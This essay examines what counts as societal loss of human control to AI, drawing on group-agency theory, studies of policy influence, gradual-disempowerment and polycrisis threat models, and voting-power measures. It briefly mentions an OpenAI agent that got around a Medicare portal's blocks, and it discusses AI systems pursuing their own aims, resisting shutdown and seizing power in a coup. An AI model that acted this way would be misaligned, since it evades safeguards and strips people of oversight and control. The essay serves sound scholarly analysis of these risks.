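The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act based on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives the example of someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

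None of these conditions requires consciousness. "Belief" and "goal" here mean any internal states that do the same job as a person's beliefs and goals, so a robot or a firm can have them. Whether a machine could feel anything is a separate question, and List regards conscious AI as very hypothetical.

One sign of agency, which List takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that people can predict a thing's behaviour well by treating it as an agent. This works for a chess computer but not for a volcano, which physics explains better. The approach tends to work best when something gets in the agent's way. If the pool were closing because of a simple rule against services that lose money, a grant that covered the loss would keep it open, but a system with an aim that required the pool to close would look for another reason to close it.

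The OpenAI agent that got around the Medicare portal's blocks behaved in this second way, although people had given it its task. So something can be an agent without having aims of its own. A chauffeur, for example, chooses the route and avoids the roadworks but still goes where the passenger wants. A nonhuman agent steers a society only if its own aims help determine where the society goes.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual. The assistant could do little about the pool without residents who consult it and a council that listens to them. But this dependence seems to affect how much the assistant can achieve more than whether it has an aim.

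### Who loses control in each case?

| Why the pool closed | Who has lost control | Who or what steers | What could reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gave orders to an obedient AI system | Everyone except the owner | A human | The owner changes their mind |
| An AI system pursued its own aim | Everyone, including the owner | A nonhuman agent | People stop or retrain the system, if they still can |
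| Several systems reacted to one another | Everyone | No single agent | People change how the systems interact |
| A developer built a norm into a widely used model | The people who live under the norm | The developer, perhaps without meaning to | The developer revises the norm, or the town replaces it |

The case in which the owner is steering is the easiest to describe. The residents have lost control and a human, the owner, has gained it. The AI system may be an excellent agent, but it follows the owner's directions, as a chauffeur does.

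When a system has its own aim, the owner is as powerless as everyone else. It can be hard to say when an aim is a system's own, since people built and trained the system. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but can't normally be held responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is useful, though developers, unlike parents of adults, can often retrain what they made. If developers can easily remove an aim and choose not to, the aim starts to look like theirs.

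It is harder to tell who is steering when many systems interact. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a hypothetical "production web" in which companies supply one another with no human involvement, which could separate the economy completely from what people value. According to *TASRA*, automated processes can harm society even when nobody in particular is primarily responsible for them, and perhaps because nobody is. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also includes risks that emerge only when systems are combined and that exceed the sum of the parts. An engineer who tested each system separately might therefore find nothing to correct.

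The web as a whole might be an agent, but not merely because its systems act together. List says that when workers strike or villagers cooperate, the agents are still the individual people. By the same reasoning, the town's three systems are at most three agents. The web could count as an agent if it began to protect itself, for instance by finding a new supplier whenever the council shut one down. *TASRA* compares a production web to colonies that at first depended on their home country and later became independent enough to revolt.

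If steering requires an intention, as Mayntz holds, nothing steers the town with three interacting systems. But its residents have still lost their say to automated systems that push decisions in a consistent direction. This distinguishes the town from the court swamped with fake evidence. It seems reasonable to count the town as a case of societal subversion, using "steer" in a loose sense that does not require a single agent. A stricter definition would exclude even a society in which machines made every decision, if no machine had planned the result.

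### When a company's defaults become public norms

The employee's guideline about public money is a small example of what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call normative centralisation. Developers of the most advanced models write documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how a model should behave. These documents affect the policy advice the model gives, which framings of a question it treats as legitimate and which requests it refuses. A government that buys the model for its ministries also gets the values its developer wrote into these documents.

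Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare dependence on an AI model with dependence on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but one whose officials draft policy with a model may not notice any pressure, because the model refuses very little and its answers lean one way. The model does exactly what its developer intended, so aligning it better with the developer's wishes would not help.

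Buyers can adjust a model, and developers revise their documents under political and commercial pressure. Countries can also adapt open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. A model's defaults therefore matter most where a government lacks the skill or the mandate to change them. Even a group of countries with its own model would have to decide whose values to put into it.

The residents of such a country have lost some control over their public norms to the developer. They have not lost control over society's direction if parliament can notice the norm and replace it. If parliament can't, control may have passed to people elsewhere, or to a nonhuman agent, since the developer is a company and some philosophers think that a company is itself a nonhuman agent.

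### Are states and corporations already nonhuman agents?

List thinks that groups such as firms and states can be agents. Economists explain what firms do by giving them beliefs and goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if nobody can explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is a provisional reason to think that it is one. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware.

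It may seem that a firm's goals are just shorthand for those of its managers. But a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Suppose three councillors agree to keep a pool open only if it is safe, affordable and popular, and they vote on each point separately:

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Popular? | Keep it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
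| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the council's rule requires it to keep the pool open, although every councillor thinks it should close. Anyone predicting what the council will do has to know its rule as well as its members' opinions.

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that people have been building powerful artificial agents, in the form of states and corporations, since the seventeenth century. These agents made people richer and longer-lived, but they also fought world wars. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man" in *Leviathan* (1651). According to Runciman, Hobbes thought this artificial man was no cleverer than its members, but could act on a scale no person could and would keep working even with a fool in charge.

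If Runciman is right, nonhuman agents have been steering societies for centuries. Defining loss of human control only as steering by a nonhuman agent would then be of little use, because every modern country would meet the definition. The definition also has to distinguish steering by a ministry from steering by an AI system.

The obvious difference is that people staff the ministry. In List's more precise terms, people *constitute* a group agent but usually only *cause* an AI system. A ministry can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system may carry on with little or no human input once somebody has switched it on. Clerks can refuse an order, leak it, carry it out slowly or resign, and a minister who expects this will avoid giving some orders. People also bring in knowledge from outside the ministry. For example, a clerk who takes her children to the pool knows something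 about it that isn't in the budget papers.

Staffing is a limited protection, though. The councillors in the table fill every seat on their council and still get a result that none of them wants. Officials have also carried out terrible orders. Staffing gives many people the chance to object, but they may not take it.

Those places can disappear while the institution remains. A tax office that replaces its clerks with AI systems may keep its name, legal powers and targets, and outsiders may hardly notice. Runciman writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape their human make-up entirely, but that thinking machines may change this. He worries that states, corporations and AI systems could cooperate with one another and leave people out.

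This is a good reason to define societal subversion in terms of automated systems rather than nonhuman agents. A state staffed by people may govern badly or ignore its citizens, but it isn't automated. The drawback of this definition is that automation is a matter of degree. A ministry in which AI does everything except sign the letters is effectively automated, but if its clerks left one by one, nobody could say exactly when it became so.

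### Should AI count as a fourth societal actor?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla, which sits where it wants while everyone else adjusts. They think laws go wrong by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, because none of these categories accounts for how AI systems shift power between the other actors.

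Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that something functions as an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. One example is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account. A market does not qualify, because it has no clear boundary and nobody can trace a particular decision to it. They say the criterion describes how AI systems function and implies nothing about consciousness or legal personhood. They point out that the law came to treat corporations as actors because it was practical, not because anyone thought corporations had souls.

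The proposal draws attention to decisions that no official remembers making. But its criterion is much weaker than List and Pettit's because it doesn't require goals. A traffic light arguably meets it. Drivers plan around the light, treat red as an instruction and can't easily overrule it, yet nobody thinks that traffic lights steer the town. An AI system could therefore be a societal actor without steering anything. If markets don't count as societal actors, a web of interacting AI systems may not count either, although it could have a larger effect than any single system in it.

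One of their examples also fits the criterion rather poorly. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the authority of AI is fragile, but it is also evidence that the government could override the algorithm.

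The best argument against calling systems actors is that it hides the people responsible for them. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking his flight. The airline's staff later told him that he couldn't. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

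In Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford described companies that answer complaints by saying that the algorithm did it. She calls this sort of excuse "accountability laundering". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" makes it less clear who is responsible than saying that a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

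Corporations are a possible counterexample, because recognising them as agents can make it easier to hold someone responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as seemed appropriate for the disaster. List, following Pettit, argues that the company itself should have been held responsible. However, a court can take a company's money or permits, and most AI systems have neither.

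List therefore suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can reason morally or someone has accepted liability for it. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that requiring AI to reason morally is too demanding, and that transferring liability fills the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

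In some cases, it may be impossible to find a person responsible for an AI agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while their agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. An agent with its own bank accounts could keep trading shares for a long time. A court that insisted a human must be responsible would still not know whom to summon.

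These cases are unusual. In most others, the objection is right about responsibility but less convincing as a reason not to describe a system as the source of a decision. On List's account, a system can be the source of a decision and people can still be responsible for it if they knowingly operate the system, authorise its use or design it. In the town, those people would be the clerk who runs the budget system, the council that bought it and the supplier that built it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that their label does not settle who is accountable.

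Spreading responsibility across many people can also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed primary responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on those who govern it. But they also gave moderate to high responsibility for many risks to the organisations that deploy AI, to infrastructure providers and to users. The study warns that this can create an "accountability sink", in which everyone shares the responsibility without anyone actually holding it.

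### Is rule by one person with machines a loss of human control?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Suppose one person succeeds and then governs a country through AI systems that obey every order, and nobody else has any say. Have humans lost control?

One answer is that humans have not lost control of this country, because a human still steers it. This is close to Bales's account of disenfranchisement, in which rule by a single person is enough to prevent it. This answer keeps the concept of lost human control focused on what is new about AI, and it makes clear that a person is responsible rather than a rogue machine.

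The drawback is that "human control" can then describe a country in which millions of people control nothing. The answer also depends heavily on whether the ruler is alive. If the ruler died and the machines carried on, no human would be steering, although everyone else's situation would be unchanged. Bales's remark about a plan left behind by an extinct humanity suggests a way to avoid this, since the ruler's standing orders might still count as human direction. But the country would then remain under human control after the ruler's death for as long as the machines followed those orders.

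The other answer is yes, because most people no longer steer society. This fits the criterion of meaningful input much better, but it is too broad. Absolute monarchs and military juntas also shut out most of their subjects, so human control would have been lost many times before computers existed, and AI would only be the latest means of losing it. Earlier rulers needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. The tyranny of a ruler who could use AI instead would be harder to end, but a person would still be in control.

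Each answer is right about a different part of the definition of societal subversion. The coup takes away people's meaningful input, but it falls outside the definition because a human does the steering. Losing popular control to another human may be just as bad as losing control to a machine, and could last as long.

A ruler who takes power using AI may not stay in charge. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that a successful coup would in one way be good news about alignment, since machines capable of taking over a country would have done so for the person who asked. But the reader argued that the attempt would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the machines to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control them at the same time.

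A ruler with perfectly loyal machines could still lose control, because one person can't read everything a government produces. The machines would have to draft the options, summarise the evidence and report the results. The tests of meaningful input apply to a dictator as well as to a council. If the ruler can't understand the decisions, never learns of the alternatives and approves every proposal, the machines are steering the country even though a human is formally in charge.

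## Were people ever in control of society's direction?

A ruler who approves every proposal from loyal machines has lost control of the country, but the ruler's subjects never had it. Some critics think ordinary people in democracies are in much the same position. If elites or technology have always determined where society goes, then the public has no control for AI to take away.

### How much influence do ordinary citizens have?

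The best-known evidence for this objection comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th percentile of income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, as a stand-in for economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

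The views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. But average citizens and the affluent often want the same things, so politicians could be listening to only one group and still please the other. Gilens and Page therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each group's views while holding the others constant. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and only 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A proposed change had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

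Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". But their model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, perhaps partly because the measures were crude, so it is weak evidence that anyone, including the affluent, was firmly in control.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data and found that majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6%). On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

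The political scientist Peter Enns argued that policy represents middle-income people well even when their views differ from those of the affluent. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he looked at policies on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found that both groups still tended to like the same ones most. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed only the middle-income group.

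However, people can get what they want without having a say. If politicians listened only to the affluent, people in the middle would often be pleased with the result, but they would fail the counterfactual test because the result would have been the same if they had wanted something else. Gilens (2015) made this distinction in his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, and Enns agreed in *Reconsidering the Middle* that representation by coincidence can be worrying.

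### A statistical trap

A more recent criticism concerns whether the data show that ordinary people lack influence at all. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation *, argues that this seemingly sensible step can make a group's influence disappear. Four invented policies illustrate the problem:

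| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor has a 10-point better chance, so the poor seem to matter. But someone who puts all four together will find a 35% chance at 30% support, an average of

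(45 + 25) / 2 = 35%

at 50% support, and 35% again at 70%. The poor now seem to have no influence at all. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within each group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

The last column would be exactly the same if officials ignored the poor completely and gave each policy a chance of adoption equal to 10% plus half its support among the affluent. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than to another. But he finds that policy does reflect the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups.

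The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes. In their exchange, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?* (2026), Gelman points out that Enns also finds policies more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other people do, which sounds close to the usual view that the rich have more influence. Enns doubts that this reflects an advantage, since officials rarely know how the groups' opinions compare, and he thinks something else must explain it. The two agree that the data reveal little about the very rich, since someone at the 90th percentile might belong to a family of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

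The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence on policy looks much weaker now than it did in 2014, but nobody has shown that they have much. These studies also cover only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, so they can't detect agenda control (the power to decide which proposals are considered) or measure how people influence large trends by working, buying and moving. Even if Gilens and Page were right, the influence would still belong to humans. A society in which the affluent decide everything is still under human control, though that control is very unequal, and the affluent could lose it to AI.

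### Does technology set its own course?

Another version of the objection holds that technology, rather than an elite, has always controlled society's direction. The French thinker Jacques Ellul is its best-known advocate, and Langdon Winner examined the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this view, which scholars call technological determinism. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum is still the main force. If the strong form were true, AI would be only the latest technology to direct society.

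Jedlička thinks history mostly contradicts determinism. Britain's railway companies fought a "gauge war" over how far apart the rails should be, which Parliament settled with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them standard. Engineering alone didn't determine the outcome in either country. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it.

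The American example is only partly reassuring, because the railway gauge standard was largely a by-product of decisions made for other reasons, including in the Civil War. A society can end up in a state that nobody chose even when human decisions shape its technology.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to the objection that people were never in control. If institutions have served people largely because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, people could lose the protection of being needed even if they had never controlled anything. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that institutions have treated people well. States have seized property and committed genocide. But institutions still depended on people, which left people some influence and tended to bring down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

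The state is the clearest case. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Rulers who needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, an argument that Kulveit and colleagues take from the historian Charles Tilly. They think investment in education also helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

AI could remove these needs one at a time. If most tax came from the profits of AI companies, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or productive. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders for reasons of conscience, and surveillance systems might let a government stop a protest before it began. Politicians could still pass the laws but ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

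*Rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their people, are the nearest thing to a test of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become less responsive to their citizens, because rulers can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. But Norway is still a democracy after decades of large oil revenues, although it was one before it found the oil. Democracies also look after pensioners, who pay less tax than workers and don't fight in wars, but do vote. So votes may keep protecting people after the state stops needing them, but nobody knows for how long.

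People have money to spend mainly because others pay for their work. Their spending influences what companies make, and they can also strike or boycott a company they dislike. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose most of their wages and much of this influence, unless someone redistributed the income. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions could lose business to one that let AI make them. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make them easier to replace.

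Wages might be a poor warning that people are losing control. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Owning shares may not protect people. The English landed aristocracy had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, which until now has required people to adopt them and pass them on. A good recipe spreads because people like the food. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create, spread and consume ideas without people.

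Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survived partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

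However, being useful to an institution does not in itself give people a say in it. A farmer feeds an ox because it pulls the plough, but the ox has no input into what the farm grows. A state that educates children only because it wants better soldiers is treating them rather like the ox. People gain input when they can use an institution's need for them as leverage, for example by striking, refusing an order or withholding taxes. If AI made people unnecessary, they could lose both this leverage and the good treatment they received for being useful, but only the loss of leverage would reduce their input into society's direction.

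### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these institutions to correct another can backfire. If the economy stopped serving people, for example, voters could make the state tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People could then keep buying things, but the state would gain power over them, because they would depend on it for income while it no longer depended on them for taxes.

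Something similar could happen with culture. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counted as manipulative, and so would gain power over what its citizens heard. Citizens could try to prevent abuse by taking more direct control of the government, but the government would then be more exposed to whatever an AI-driven culture had led them to want.

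Harm can also spread through ordinary kinds of influence. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

These examples show that a correction in one area can weaken people's position in another, but not that it must. A state could pay everyone an income and also strengthen its courts and elections. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

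### Wouldn't people fight back?

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues have underestimated how people would react. In his view, their scenario contains feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it, and society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He regards this as a form of technological determinism and proposes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome.

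People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it describes, as widespread fear of losing control to AI might. People can organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did more recently to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

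Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as global and uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly. Early technical and political choices may be hard to reverse, as they were with railway gauges. AI companions could also divide people, since some will grow attached to them and others will resent them as a restriction on their freedom.

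He calls the most dramatic possibility a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold at which AI advances far beyond earlier limits. In a social singularity, people's expectation of reaching that threshold changes society so much that AI development changes direction. This might happen before AI reaches the threshold, or might prevent AI from ever reaching it.

Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time much as Kulveit and colleagues describe before sudden unrest interrupted it. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures people consider rather than to forecast one.

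The best reply to Jedlička is that AI could reduce people's leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution often succeeds when soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of leverage, so people might find it harder to resist just as they had more reason to. Jedlička himself says that revolts like the Luddites' often had only a short-lived effect. Competition also limits what a country can achieve by holding back on AI. If some countries gave up its economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence.

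This reply is strong if people wait until machines have replaced them, but much weaker if they act early. Jedlička's central point is that people can fear a technology well before it arrives, so which side is right depends largely on when people act. The two sides disagree about how likely people are to lose control, but they could agree on what would count as losing it. A successful revolt would be good evidence that people still had meaningful input.

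Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests another way resistance could fail. A polycrisis is a set of problems that make one another worse. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm that interact to do much more damage than they would separately, resulting in a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that power starts out spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals, so the catastrophe doesn't begin with a machine that wants to take over.

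Harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes it harder for the state to function. Repeated cyberattacks and accidents can use up money and attention. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may not notice how bad things are, or may have little reason to help. If disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is happening, they will struggle to agree on what to do.

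One possible result is what Bales calls *systemic control loss*, in which competition pushes powerful groups to hand most decisions to AI systems. Each system serves a narrow interest or pursues something easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of human wellbeing. Society's direction then emerges from how the systems interact. People might want to intervene but be unable to identify the source of the problem or afraid to act alone.

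This complicates Jedlička's argument, because the conflict he expects could leave society less able to regain control. But Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to take seriously. He deliberately leaves out interactions that might help, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, so his model can't show that the corrective reactions Jedlička describes would be too weak.

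The two accounts of gradual loss also differ in what people living through it would notice. In a polycrisis, hospitals lose power and people riot. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, crime might fall and public services might improve while people's influence disappeared, so there would be much less to alarm anyone.

### A loss compared with what?

People's present influence over society's direction can be compared with the influence they had before, the influence they could have had, or a fixed minimum that every society should meet. The objection that people never had control, and so cannot lose it, assumes the first comparison.

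Suppose two landowning families ran a town for a century. Residents could vote, but the families chose the candidates and owned the newspaper. The families have since moved away, and an AI system now runs the town. It asks residents about bus routes, parks and opening hours, and changes its plans if enough of them object. But it sets taxes and decides what to build without their input, and they have no practical way to overrule or replace it.

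| Baseline | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influence people once had | Under the families, residents had no say even over the buses | Gain |
| Influence they could have had | The same system could have drafted budgets for residents to choose from | Loss |
| A fixed minimum, such as being able to change the town's largest decisions | Residents fell short of it before and still do | No change |

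The town is the same in every row, so someone who reports that its residents have or haven't lost control tells us very little unless they also name a baseline.

The historical baseline is the easiest to support with evidence, but it depends on the date chosen. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) found that after the US Supreme Court loosened limits on political spending in *Citizens United* (2010), the top 1% of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions and legislators' votes became more responsive to the wealthy. A study of AI starting from 2005 could therefore attribute to AI a change that people had made. The historical baseline is also unfair to people who have never had much say, because a small improvement on a bad past counts as a gain even if a machine makes every important decision.

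Bales also uses the second baseline, the influence people could have had, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Bales counts it as a catastrophe if humanity permanently misses much better futures that were within reach, even if life under AI isn't grim. Kulveit and colleagues describe an "enormous loss of human potential" that need not lower anyone's quality of life. This baseline can detect a loss in a comfortable society that has given up most of its possibilities. But nearly every society falls short of what it could have been, so almost all would show a loss, and its size would depend on which alternatives someone considered realistic.

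The conclusion also depends on what is compared. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Artists have better tools, and digital media carry traditional knowledge further. Yet these cultures are now marginal within the states around them. Someone who looked only at the art would see a gain and miss the loss of influence.

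A fixed minimum avoids the original objection, since people can lack meaningful input whether or not they ever had it. However, someone has to decide where the minimum lies, and a steep decline in input that stopped just above it would not count. Falling below the minimum would also show only that people lack control, not that they lost it.

Societal subversion, as defined so far, requires both that people lack meaningful input, which is judged against a minimum, and that they *no longer* have it, which is judged against the past. The landowners' town therefore falls outside the definition because its residents had no meaningful input before, even though a machine now steers the town and they can't change any large decision. Anyone who finds that result absurd has a good reason to drop "no longer" from the definition.

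## Can control over collective decisions be put into numbers?

Whichever baseline someone chooses, they need a way to compare how much control people have at two times. Moon and Boudreaux tried to provide one for RAND in April 2026, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Boudreaux told RAND that the two modelled a group of people deciding together, added AI members, and looked at how small changes affected who could settle a question.

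RAND's summary of Moon and Boudreaux's report lists the measures they propose but gives no formulas. The town council calculations in this section therefore apply the same ideas in a simple, made-up example and are not Moon and Boudreaux's own.

### Decisive coalitions

A *decisive coalition* is a set of deciders who can settle an outcome if they agree. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Formally, a coalition is decisive for one option over another if the whole group ranks the first option higher whenever every coalition member does, whatever the others prefer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a coalition simply "decisive" only if this holds for every pair of options. A committee that can choose between any two bus routes but has no say over taxes would not meet this stricter definition.

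A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. On a council of five that decides by majority, any four members who agree can pass a budget, but they could spare one. The minimal coalitions are the groups of three, and there are

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

of them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (for the council, how many humans and how many AI systems they contain). They think these metrics suit many kinds of decision-making, so researchers could compare domains and notice when a loss of human control speeds up.

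In RAND's model, people can lose control in three ways. Fewer people may hold decision-making roles, which RAND calls "human disenfranchisement" (Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean something else). AI systems may become decision-makers themselves. Or AI systems may gain agenda control and shape which options people can choose from.

### Fewer people or more machines

Suppose two of the council's five members retire and the town leaves their seats empty. Any two of the remaining three members can now pass a budget, so there are 3 minimal coalitions instead of 10, and each has two members instead of three. Every coalition is still entirely human, so the composition metric stays the same, and it would stay the same even if members kept leaving until one person decided everything.

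The town in the example gave the empty seats to AI systems instead. The size of a minimal coalition then stays at three, but its members change:

| AI members out of five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If three humans and two AI systems vote on a budget, the humans can pass it without AI support only if all three agree. Of the other nine three-member coalitions, six contain two humans and one AI system, and three contain one human and both AI systems. The AI systems can't pass anything by themselves.

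How fast people seem to be losing control depends on what someone counts. The first AI member eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, so by that count most of the damage happens immediately. But if someone counts the places that people hold in all ten coalitions, the decline is steady. With two AI members, people hold

(1 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 30 = 60%

of the places, which is just their share of the seats.

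Counting all-human coalitions can be misleading in a large body. In a parliament of 101 members, 20 of them AI systems, fewer than one in ten million of the possible 51-member majorities would be all human. Yet the humans could outvote the AI systems whenever 51 of the 81 agreed. A more useful measure is how much agreement people need before they can act without AI support. In this parliament they need 51 out of 81, while on the council they need three out of three.

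### When AI members vote together

The table counts each AI member as a separate decider, but two systems from the same supplier might always vote the same way. They would then have more influence than their number of seats suggests.

Shares of votes are often a poor guide to influence. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members have 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority, so all three have the same power. A member can even have a vote and no power. *Voting power*, on the mathematics website Numbers and Shapes, gives an example from the early European Community, where a proposal needed 12 votes. Every member except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never make the difference.

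Power indices measure how much influence each member of a voting body has over its decisions. One of the best known is the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which the British scientist Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. A member has a *swing* whenever the others' votes are split so that a proposal would pass with that member's support and fail without it. The member's index is the number of swings divided by the number of ways the others could vote.

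If the council's five members all vote independently, the other four can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A member has a swing when exactly two of the four are in favour, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways, so everyone's index is

6 / 16 = 0.375.

The two AI systems have 40% of the seats and 40% of the total power.

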